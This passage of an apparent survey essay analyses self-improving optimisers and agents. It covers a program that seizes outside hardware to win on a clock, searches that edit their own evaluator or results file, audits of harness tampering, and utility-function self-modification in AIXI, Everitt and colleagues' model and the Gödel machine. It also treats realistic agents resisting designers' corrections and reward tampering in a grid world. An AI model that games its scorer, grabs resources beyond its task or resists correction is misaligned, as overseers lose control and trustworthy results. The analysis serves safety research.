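### Counting steps

A fixed count of steps puts program 2 first and program 3 last. In practice, engineers often obtain the count from the processor, which can keep a tally of instructions while a program runs. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, a benchmark for the speed of code written by language models, justify this with a textbook formula:

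CPU time = instruction count × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle

They treat the last two factors as properties of the machine, so only the first depends on the program. In their tests on a single machine, counts and timings had correlations between 0.96 and 1. The counts were also about a thousand times steadier, varying by 0.003 to 0.005% across repeated runs of the same program, while the timings varied by about 2.4 to 5.7%.

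Program 3 breaks the assumption behind the formula because it changes the machine. In 100 seconds, the original computer can perform at most 10¹¹ of the program's steps, and the outside hardware performs the other 10¹². A counter on the original processor would therefore give program 3 a score of at most 10¹¹, which is lower and therefore better than program 2's 4 × 10¹¹. A step count rules out program 3 only if it includes the steps run on outside hardware.

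Even a complete count misses real gains made entirely inside the machine. Suppose the computer had eight processor cores, each performing 10⁹ steps a second. A program with twice as many steps as program 2, divided evenly among the cores, would finish in 100 seconds, as fast as program 3 but without outside help. It would still rank below program 2 on the count.

Memory causes the same trouble. A solver that minimised arithmetic operations would have rejected the method in *FlashAttention* (2022), which does more arithmetic than standard attention but finishes sooner because it accesses main memory less. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each token in a text to the others. A graphics chip has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory beside its processing units. Standard attention writes a table of all the pairs of tokens to the main memory and reads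 it back. For a text of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, this takes on the order of Nd + N² accesses to the main memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory, and during training it recomputes some values instead of fetching them. With a fast memory of size M, it needs on the order of N²d²/M accesses, many times fewer at the usual sizes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard implementations.

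How well a step count predicts running time therefore depends on the program. Peng and colleagues tested solutions to short programming exercises, where the number of instructions mostly determines the running time. In large neural networks, moving data can take longer than the arithmetic.

Researchers who train language models to write fast code have used both counts and clocks. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses instruction counts as the reward, because the operating system's scheduling makes clock times vary. *Afterburner* (2025) uses measured running time and memory, because theoretical step counts leave out the effects of the compiler, the cache and work that the processor does in parallel. Neither paper gives safety as the reason for its choice. Counts also have a commercial attraction because they barely change between runs, which bears on the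 worry that competition will drive companies from fixed estimates to clocks.

### Predicting time on an isolated machine

An evaluator can also predict each program's running time from a model of the computer that includes the processor and memory but no network and nothing outside the computer's case. Under this model, program 3 takes 1.1 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 1,100 seconds, the longest of the three, and the solver again picks program 2.

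One way to do this is to use gem5, which simulates a processor in detail. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023) describes a collection of human improvements to C++ programs, labelled with running times from more than 42.8 million gem5 simulations. A deterministic program gets the same time in every simulation. Because gem5 models the internal workings of the processor, its times can also reflect some gains that a bare count would miss.

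Prediction can be statistical instead. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) used machine learning to predict how long an algorithm will take on a new problem from features of that problem. They mention using such predictions to choose among a portfolio of algorithms, which is the choice this solver faces. Such a predictor can work without any information about routers or offices, but whether it is truly isolated depends on where its training data came from. If some of the recorded times came from programs like program 3, the predictor might learn that programs with certain features finish early, without representing why.

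Simulation is slow, and *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) adds that gem5 doesn't necessarily reflect performance on a physical machine. A solver that relies on gem5 may pick a program that is fast only in the simulator.

The step count and the isolated model also miss outside gains that the owner would have welcomed. If the extra hardware were a spare server that the owner was happy to lend, choosing program 2 would waste 300 seconds. The owner could add the server to the model, but then somebody has to decide what belongs in it and keep it up to date.

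### Predicting time with the whole world model

Now suppose the evaluator uses everything the system knows to predict running times. It predicts that program 3 will gain the hardware and finish in 100 seconds, so it chooses program 3. This requires no change to the solver's objective, which is still to choose the program with the shortest predicted time.

The prediction has to be fairly confident. Let p be the probability that program 3 gets the hardware, and suppose that if it fails, it simply runs on the original machine for 1,100 seconds. Its average time is then

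100p + 1,100(1 − p) = 1,100 − 1,000p seconds

This is less than 400 only if p is greater than 0.7. A solver that minimises average time would therefore choose program 2 if its world model gave program 3, say, a 60% chance of success, even though program 3 would have worked. Vague knowledge of the outside world isn't enough to make the solver choose program 3. If the owner sealed the computer so that program 3 could gain nothing, an accurate world model would predict 1,100 seconds for it, just as the isolated model does.

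### Timing each candidate

In the fourth design, the system has no world model. A proposer produces programs, and the evaluator runs each one and times it. If the proposer produces program 3, the evaluator times it at 100 seconds and program 3 wins.

Timing is noisy. Peng and colleagues cite a case in which two timings of the same program, in the same environment, differed by a factor of 1.91. Even errors of that size would not change the order of the programs in this example, which differ by factors of 2.5 and 4.

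The outcome then depends on whether the proposer produces program 3. Suppose a blind proposer, which makes random changes, has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a program of this kind on each trial. In a million trials it produces 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.001 such programs on average, so the evaluator has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving one. An informed proposer, which has some information about what lies outside the computer, might have a one-in-a-thousand chance on each trial. With the same evaluator and the same number of trials, it produces 10⁶ × 10⁻³ = 1,000 such programs on average.

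These odds are invented, and real ones could be far higher or lower, but they show why blindness can be a practical protection. At 100 seconds a trial, a million trials would occupy one computer for just over three years, and the billion trials that the blind proposer needs on average would take about 3,200 years. Engineers would normally time candidates on shorter practice problems, which allows more trials but leaves less time for outside hardware to provide a benefit.

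The protection is weaker if the search can reach program 3 in stages. Suppose the program needs three separate pieces of code, and a random change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing each. The chance of getting all three at once is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, the one in a billion assumed above. But if each piece saves a little time by itself, the evaluator will keep the first piece while the proposer looks for the second. The search then needs about a thousand trials for each piece, or 3,000 in all.

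Designers also have a reason to give the proposer more information. Shah and Kathrotia report that an optimiser searching for a better harness improves little on the starting one when it receives only scores or short summaries, and does better with a searchable folder of earlier code and full records of earlier runs. If those runs took place on a connected machine, the records may also describe the machine's surroundings.

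Access to the world model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the solver to reach outside. The clock can select program 3 without a world model. An evaluator that counts every step will select program 2, even if a proposer with the entire world model repeatedly submits program 3.

Even so, the evaluator may have to run a program to count its steps. On a connected machine, each of the informed proposer's thousand programs would try to acquire outside hardware during the count before losing. To prevent these attempts, the evaluator would have to count steps in a simulator or on a sealed machine.

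### An evaluator that the search can edit

In the last design, the search can change the evaluator or the file where it keeps its results, so it can record a time of zero seconds for any program. If it does this for program 1, the solver adopts program 1, which still takes 1,000 seconds to produce an answer. Program 3 loses its advantage, because its 100 seconds is a worse score than zero. An editable evaluator can thus make the search less likely to choose outside hardware, while also making it useless for finding fast programs.

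Such an edit needs very little knowledge of the world. The proposer has to find the right file, but it is probably much more likely to change one number there by accident than to write program 3 by accident. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit the published runs of four self-improving systems and one automated research system. The model flagged edits that compromised some part of the improvement process in all five, although people checked only a sample of its judgements.

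An owner who times the winner again with a separate clock will notice the difference between zero and 1,000 seconds. A false record of 390 seconds for program 2 would be harder to catch. Preventing the edit altogether is somewhat less convenient, because Shah and Kathrotia point out that a system is simpler to set up when its grading scripts and logs are in the same workspace as everything else.

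### When the solver can rewrite its scoring rule or its proposer

A self-improving solver might be allowed to replace its scoring rule openly. What happens then depends on how it judges the replacement.

Suppose the solver that counts steps considers switching to a clock, which would pick program 3 instead of program 2. If it compares these choices by the old rule, it keeps counting steps, because program 3 takes 1.1 × 10¹² steps and program 2 takes 4 × 10¹¹. If its owners tell it to adopt whichever rule brings the answer sooner, it switches to the clock, because program 3 takes 100 seconds and program 2 takes 400. It then selects the program that its original design ruled out. If the solver instead scores each new rule by that rule's own measure, nothing can beat a rule that gives every program zero seconds.

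An isolated model can stop being isolated less conspicuously, through ordinary attempts to make it more accurate. It predicts 1,100 seconds for program 3, which takes 100. Any revision that corrects this error has to represent the effect of the outside hardware in some form. But the error never appears while the solver runs only the programs it picks, because it picks program 2, and the model correctly predicts that program 2 will take 400 seconds. Engineers would see the error if they also ran a random sample of the rejected programs, which is a sensible way to check a predictor.

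The solver that uses its whole world model already picks program 3. It would replace its rule with a step count only if something other than speed decided which rule to use. For the solver with an editable evaluator, permission to rewrite the rule only authorises what the search could already do. The drawback of keeping the scoring rule out of the search's reach, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend, is that people then have to find and repair a bad rule themselves, including one that keeps rejecting programs like FlashAttention.

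If the solver counts every step, or predicts time on an isolated machine, rewriting the proposer may help it discover an algorithm that needs only 10¹¹ steps, but it can't move program 3 up the ranking. If the solver uses the whole world model, program 3 ranks first as soon as it is among the candidates, so a better proposer only finds it sooner.

The change is greatest when the evaluator uses a clock and the proposer starts out blind. If the solver judges each new proposer by how fast its best programs run, it will tend to keep changes that help the proposer find speed anywhere, including outside the computer. For example, a change might let the proposer read the network's documentation, or learn from the logs which earlier programs finished unusually early. The proposer doesn't need to become as well informed as the one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. If rewriting raised its chance from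 one in a billion to one in a million, a million trials would produce one program of this kind on average, and at least one about 63% of the time. A single such program is enough, because it will have the fastest time and so rank first.

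## Mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves

The solver in the worked example could rewrite its own scoring rule, and its behaviour depended on which rule was used to judge the rewrite. Theorists have studied the same problem for ideal agents, which always find the action that is best by their own standard. No real search comes close to this, but assuming it makes proofs possible. The results depend mostly on whether the agent considers an action's effects on itself when it calculates the action's value.

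### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the formal counterpart of Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's paper. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what the environment is, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives. It chooses its action at step k by the rule

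aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" and each Σ give what it ranges over. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the present step and m is the last step the agent plans for.
- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards.
- U is a universal computer, which can run any program.
- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
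- "arg max" picks the action for which everything to its right is greatest.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that would turn the agent's actions into a given series of observations and rewards. Each program q has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. The sum excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already received. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until step m. The alternating maxima and sums mean that the agent averages over what the environment might send and assumes that it will again take the best action at each later step.

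The Cartesian boundary comes from the term U(q, a₁…aₘ), in which a program q takes actions as inputs and returns observations and rewards. The program can't return an action or alter the calculation that picks one. Some q may describe a room containing a computer and a person who rewires it. But this q must still accept whatever action the formula supplies next, because the later maximisations belong to the rule and not to any hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it treats its policy (its way of choosing actions) as something that no event in the environment can overwrite.

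AIXI can still represent some consequences of damage. A program can describe a world in which rewards stop forever after a certain action, and AIXI will avoid that action if the program has enough weight. But no program can describe a world in which an action changes how well AIXI chooses afterwards.

AIXI's optimiser has complete read access to its world model, since the maximisation uses every program in the sum. But it can't consider a change to itself, because the model doesn't include the optimiser. Full access to a world model matters for self-improvement only if the model includes some information about the system's own workings.

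AIXI would also have no reason to take over the accounts department's processors, because its formula does not penalise computation. No real computer could carry out the calculation. Only agents with limited computing power face the problem of deciding what more of it is worth. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, counts this among the problems of AI systems embedded in the real world, and proposes that such systems should model themselves to make that judgement.

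The guarantees for AIXI are also weaker than its reputation suggests. Its predictions do nearly as well as those of any program on its list, with a total shortfall of at most about that program's length in bits, even if the true world isn't on the list. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known results about its actions require the true world to be on the list. A world that contained AIXI would not be on it, because the programs are computable and AIXI isn't.

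### Agents that predict their own actions

An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the same preference for short programs to the whole record of actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards). The agent still chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before.

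AIXI shifts weight between hypotheses according to how well they predicted its percepts. Joint AIXI also favours hypotheses that predicted its actions, which has an odd effect on learning. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that the agent will press the left button and that this button gives a reward, while another predicts that the agent will press the right button and that the left one gives no reward. If the agent presses left, the first hypothesis gains weight before any reward arrives, so the agent treats its own choice as evidence that the left button gives a reward.

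Wyeth and Hutter then consider a very simple environment in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward is a copy of the action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct string of rewards shrinks towards zero, although a person would notice the pattern almost at once. In ordinary AIXI's model, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, whatever the actions are.

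Rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to one removes much of the problem. They can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output, and the missing part represents the record ending. With rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in the long run in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. So in the copying environment, the unscaled model keeps assigning some probability to the record ending, but it doesn't come to expect the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works in environments with randomness, but the question is open.

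These results confirm only part of what critics commonly claim. Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment when an adversary picks its actions. In use, the agent would pick its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence. No computer program could generate that sequence, but joint AIXI is itself uncomputable, so this doesn't rule out the agent producing it. The paper leaves open whether the agent would behave well. Critics have also said that an agent unable to represent its own computer might carelessly destroy it, but none of the theorems concerns that claim.

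Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Agents and environments are then the same sort of object, so an agent's hypotheses can include environments that contain such agents. Because reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

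Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take this approach further. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. They use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, so that the predictions converge on the truth. They study how agents learn alongside one another. For example, an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can reasonably cooperate, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. Putting the agent inside the world model fills the gap in AIXI's hypotheses, but it doesn't show how the agent would judge a proposed change to its code.

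### Giving the agent the choice

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent's decision about whether to modify itself. Each action in their model has two parts: an action in the world, such as a chess move, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy leaves itself unchanged. In a second version of the model, the agent names its next utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1, and its next policy is the best policy according to that function.

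The agent's abilities in this model are deliberately exaggerated. The agent can make any change at any step and knows what each change will do. Utility that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most total utility an agent can expect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

In this model, a policy is a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns an action. A tabular reinforcement learner, like the one in Skalse's maze, therefore follows a single policy even as its table changes. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, but replacing the learning rule would.

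Everything then depends on how the agent calculates the value, Q, of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways:

- hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]
- ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]
- realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the average over what the agent might perceive next, and V is the value of everything after that under the policy in brackets. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and the one it is about to adopt is uₜ₊₁. The policy it is now evaluating is π, and the one that will actually choose its actions at the next step is πₜ₊₁. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will then have. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the new policy will choose its actions.

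### The utility function that always returns 1

In the paper's main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Its designer wants it to look for good moves. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

Some invented numbers show how the three agents differ. Let γ be 0.9, so an agent can expect at most 10. Suppose the agent's present policy earns 0.6 a step on average. After the change, all moves are equally good by the new function, so suppose the agent plays carelessly and earns 0.1 a step by the old function. The agent gives the command and makes an ordinary move in the same step.

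| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of giving the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Gives the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves it alone |

For the hedonistic agent, every step after the command scores 1, so the discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No plan can score higher, so the command is always an optimal choice for this agent. Everitt and colleagues worry that the agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, but they acknowledge that it might equally not mind being switched off.

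The realistic agent still earns 0.6 for its current move. It expects careless play from the next step on, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 by its present function, or 0.9 after discounting. The total is 1.5, so it refuses.

Theorem 16 generalises the refusal. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. The proof takes one policy change at a time. Suppose that the present policy is optimal but is about to hand over to a policy that would choose badly after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so the handover lowers the expected value of the present action. Keeping the original policy would have been better, so the present action wasn't optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

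The theorem still allows an agent to adopt different code that makes equally good moves. It also covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might act badly in a situation that should never arise. An earlier proof, from 2012, showed only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself. That result is less useful because it also holds for the ignorant agent.

### Knowing about a change and counting it

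The ignorant agent has an optimiser that doesn't model its own rewriting. It predicts the future as if its present policy would continue, so a modification makes no difference to the value it calculates, and it may or may not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. They count this as a self-modification, since a different policy now controls the rover. An ignorant rover might count the time lost in the collision, but would not count the poor driving that follows.

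Agents whose designers assumed a Cartesian boundary are typically ignorant. But Everitt and colleagues add that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still use the ignorant calculation. The agent's optimiser may even be connected to that model, but the formula for V uses the old policy where it should use the new one. An engineer who checked only which parts of the system can read which others would miss this error.

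Ignorance gives less protection here than the proposer's blindness did in the worked example. An ignorant agent has no reason to seek or avoid changes to itself, so the danger depends on how easily it can change itself by accident. Ignorance is quite safe in a route solver that can only output lists of addresses.

The realistic agent, which takes the fullest account of its own rewriting, is safe from corrupting itself but hard for other people to repair. If the designers wrote the original utility function badly and want to correct it, the agent will resist, for the same reason that it refuses the command in the chess game. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also drop any habit of exploring that lowers its expected score.

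Theorem 16 also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with what it perceives. The agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might change the chess program so that the program gives a high reward for losing. Everitt and Marcus Hutter addressed that problem in a companion paper, and later researchers have analysed such incentives with causal diagrams.

### Small mistakes in choosing

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption and keeps the rest of the model. Its agent is an ε-optimiser, meaning that the total discounted utility following its choice is at most ε less than that following the best choice.

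A small error of this kind can grow. At step t, the agent may be losing as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

compared with what it would have earned from then on under its original policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most it can be losing is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it can be losing all 10 units, which is everything there is to lose.

This happens because the agent discounts the future, so a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the first step. An agent that tolerates errors of up to ε may therefore adopt a policy that is ruinous in the distant future, because the ruin counts for so little at the first step. The more heavily the agent discounts, the sooner the ruin can come. With γ = 0.99, the agent can expect at most 100, and the same ε would allow a total loss only after more than 900 steps.

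How bad the decline is depends on why the agent discounts. Measured from the first step, the agent never loses more than ε, so nothing has gone wrong if people really care that much less about later steps. But designers often discount because long-term planning is too hard to compute, and Tětek and colleagues argue that in this case the decline is a serious problem.

Other kinds of error don't compound. They also examined agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the numbers above. If the beliefs are off by ε, the loss is at most

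2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which comes to about 1.65. These losses may be larger at first than those of the ε-optimiser, but they are the same at step 67 as at step 1. Such an agent goes on choosing what is best by its slightly mistaken lights, and it refuses any modification that looks worse by them.

The reassuring result covers only mistaken beliefs about what the environment will do. It assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy it will get when it names one, and a real system that rewrites its code is quite likely to be wrong about that. The alarming result describes only the worst case. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly, and their model does not estimate how often large errors occur. They suggest that an agent aware of its own error rate might be more reluctant to modify itself, though it would have to reason about this with the same unreliable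 methods.

### The Gödel machine

A designer could also forbid every change that the system hasn't proved to be beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003) describes such a system, the Gödel machine, in *Gödel Machines*. Of all the designs discussed here, it gives its optimiser the fullest access. The machine runs two programs side by side and can rewrite both. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs.

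The proof searcher begins with axioms of six kinds. They describe

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
- the rewards and costs
- how the environment may respond to outputs
- arithmetic and probability
- the machine's initial state, including its own code
- the utility function.

The world model is written as axioms, and *2006* (2007), a history of AI, summarises those about the environment as whatever is known about it. The searcher can therefore use the whole world model. It can also read most of the machine's current memory and add what it finds there to a proof.

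The utility function is typically the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step and T is the end of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a new program, called *switchprog*, together with a proof that

u(s with switchbit = 1, Env) > u(s with switchbit = 0, Env)

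The switchbit is a bit of memory that only a completed proof can set to 1. The current software keeps running while the bit is 0. Once it is 1, control passes to the new program, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the present software includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so a proof that switching is better also proves that switching beats waiting for anything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, and it explains why the machine doesn't simply take the first small gain it finds. The proof also covers the later rewrites that this one leads to, so the machine doesn't need to check separately whether its successor will modify itself sensibly. Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes a moment to carry out, the machine can show that it is worthwhile without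 calculating the exact utility of switching or of keeping the present software.

The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the current one. It would reject a function that always returns 1 for much the same reason the realistic agent would.

A Gödel machine can also change things outside its computer. Unlike AIXI, it has to count the time it spends computing, so it can benefit from faster hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building better hardware from the physical resources around it. If its reward were proportional to its computing speed, hardware only 12% faster would make up for the ten years, since 90 × 1.12 = 100.8.

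This is program 3 of the worked example, with a proof in place of a prediction. Another of Schmidhuber's examples has a purely formal task, to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The reward is 1/t, where t is the time taken. If the axioms described a shop that sold processors and a way of paying, the machine might be able to prove that it should buy processors first. If they described only the machine itself, it could not derive such a proof. The designers' choice of what to include about the environment in the axioms therefore has the same effect as the choice between an isolated model and the whole world model.

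### Where the Gödel machine keeps a boundary

Even in this design, a rewrite cannot alter the memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock reading and the inputs, though it can alter everything else. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits are both 1, on the assumption that only external inputs can change those bits. On a real machine, that assumption depends on the chips and wiring, and it could be false. If a program could set the bits directly, the machine's proofs would be valid but based on a false description of its hardware. For hardware that makes errors, Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version of the machine, in which theorems hold only with a certain probability, but its designers would still have to supply the right probabilities.

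The optimality theorem also requires the axioms to be consistent. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove that any rewrite is beneficial.

A more practical limit is that the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss many proofs that exist. Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off, since they can't prove these things either. This answers the logical point but not the engineering one, because people often adopt changes after trying them out. His own earlier systems did this too, measuring their reward over time and undoing self-modifications that weren't followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. An evaluator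 of that kind, like the clock in the worked example, can favour gains from outside the computer. Later software named after the Gödel machine also relies on tests instead of proofs.

### What a system can't know about itself

Demski and Garrabrant argue that no system's axioms or world model could be complete. A fully detailed model of an embedded agent's environment would have to include the agent in full detail, and so would need to be as big as the whole agent.

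This seems to conflict with Schmidhuber's claim that the Gödel machine can hold a full description of its hardware and initial software. He is right that this involves no paradox, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own code. But a program is much smaller than everything that happens when it runs. A machine with a billion bits of memory can easily store a starting program of a million bits, but it can't store a separate copy of its whole memory, because the copy would fill all the space. Schmidhuber also notes that reading can disturb what is read. For example, the pointer to the current instruction changes many times while the machine is trying to read it. The machine could work out the value from its code in some cases, but not in all.

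Everitt and colleagues' model has a similar limit, because some policies must be left without names. A policy is a rule that can name other policies, and there are always more such rules than names. So even an agent that can make "any" modification can make only those it can express.

Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true laws and starting conditions of its world and still be able to work out the consequences only roughly. Self-reference makes prediction even harder. They imagine a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of a road, while the construction team looks at the map and builds the road somewhere else, so no map would be accurate however much the mapmaker knew.

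Detailed self-knowledge can even lead an agent to a bad choice. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that knows its own code can take either five dollars or ten. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the ten unless it finds a proof that taking the five brings more. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes five it gets five, and if it takes ten it gets nothing". It would then take the five, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can work this out about itself.

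By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. Schmidhuber's machine probably avoids this particular problem because it compares one state with the same state after a single bit has changed, instead of reasoning from "if I do this".

A related obstacle, also named after Löb, prevents an agent from consistently trusting a reasoning system more powerful than itself. This is a problem for a machine that is supposed to prove the merits of its successor. In Schmidhuber's example of a Gödel machine rewriting its axioms, the machine only adds or substitutes theorems that it could already derive from the old axioms.

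"The whole system's world model" is therefore always incomplete, as a model of both the world and the system. This does little to stop a solver from reaching outside its problem, since the delivery firm's forecasting model can describe the accounts department's processors without describing itself. The incompleteness does more to weaken the argument that a well-informed agent will leave its goals alone. A realistic agent's restraint depends on predicting how a rewritten version of itself would behave, which is especially hard if the new version is more capable than the old one.

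### Why the proofs don't show which design people will build

Each of these theorems is conditional. If an agent calculates values in the realistic way, finds the best action every time and knows what each modification does, then it will make only harmless changes. Everitt and colleagues don't claim that anyone builds such agents. They associate the hedonistic kind with reinforcement learning, which optimises the reward at each step, and warn that many general AI systems use it. But training by reward doesn't guarantee that the resulting network calculates any of the three values. It may behave in ways that no single formula describes, and someone would have to examine the network to find out.

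The models also treat self-modification as distinct from the agent's other actions. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the Cartesian boundary. They add that it isn't clear what would count as a self-modification for an agent that is part of its environment, because no sharp line divides the agent from the rest of the environment. For example, if Program 3 buys a faster processor and plugs it in, one could describe this as changing the world or as changing the computer that runs the program, and the theorems apply differently in the two cases.

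None of the proofs accounts for the work and time needed to apply them, either. Writing axioms for a real computer and its surroundings would be an enormous task, and a company that waited for proofs might wait a long time for its first improvement. Hibbard discusses how hard it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and proposes that designers estimate the probability of failure and try to make it small. This is less ambitious than proof, but it lets designers use evidence from tests.

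The delivery program is neither a Gödel machine nor any of the three agents in Everitt and colleagues' model. It times each new version of its code but doesn't calculate what its future will be like under that version. Theorem 16 guarantees nothing about a search of that kind, and Theorem 14, which concerns the hedonistic agent, is no reason to expect the program to corrupt itself.

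## When an optimiser gains by influencing what it predicts or is scored on

A delivery program scored by a clock could gain by taking over the accounts department's processors. Agents that learn from rewards and programs that only make forecasts can gain in a similar way. In each case, the optimiser's actions affect its score through something its designers meant it to leave alone. Researchers draw these causal chains as diagrams so that they can check a design for them before anybody builds it.

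### Paths from a decision to a reward

A causal influence diagram shows which things in a decision problem can affect which others. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) draw squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, so the solid arrows leading out of a decision show what the agent can change. Dotted arrows into a decision show the agent's read access, meaning the information it has when it decides.

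A small diagram of an agent that learns from rewards has two paths:

- decision → state → reward
- decision → reward function → reward

The state is the situation that the agent's action brings about. The reward function is the program that turns the state into a number, the reward. The designers want the agent to get reward by improving the state. But the reward function runs on a computer, and if the agent's actions can affect that computer, the agent may get more reward by changing the program than by improving the state.

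An agent has an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The path can pass through a later decision along a dotted arrow, because changing what the agent will know then may change what it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this by asking whether the choice would matter if the agent could choose its effect on that one thing separately from its other effects. For a delivery program timed by a clock, one path runs from the choice of a rewrite through the processors and the finishing time to the score. If the evaluator instead counts every step, wherever it runs, seizing processors no longer affects the score, so that path disappears.

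A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. The rule also doesn't depend on whether the agent knows about the path. Everitt and colleagues expect such incentives to matter mainly for systems capable of using them, and leave open whether using them requires advanced causal reasoning. The blind proposer in the worked example needed no such reasoning, only a clock and a great many trials.

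### Scoring plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each −1 or +1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on one of two other squares. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both numbers to +1 and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

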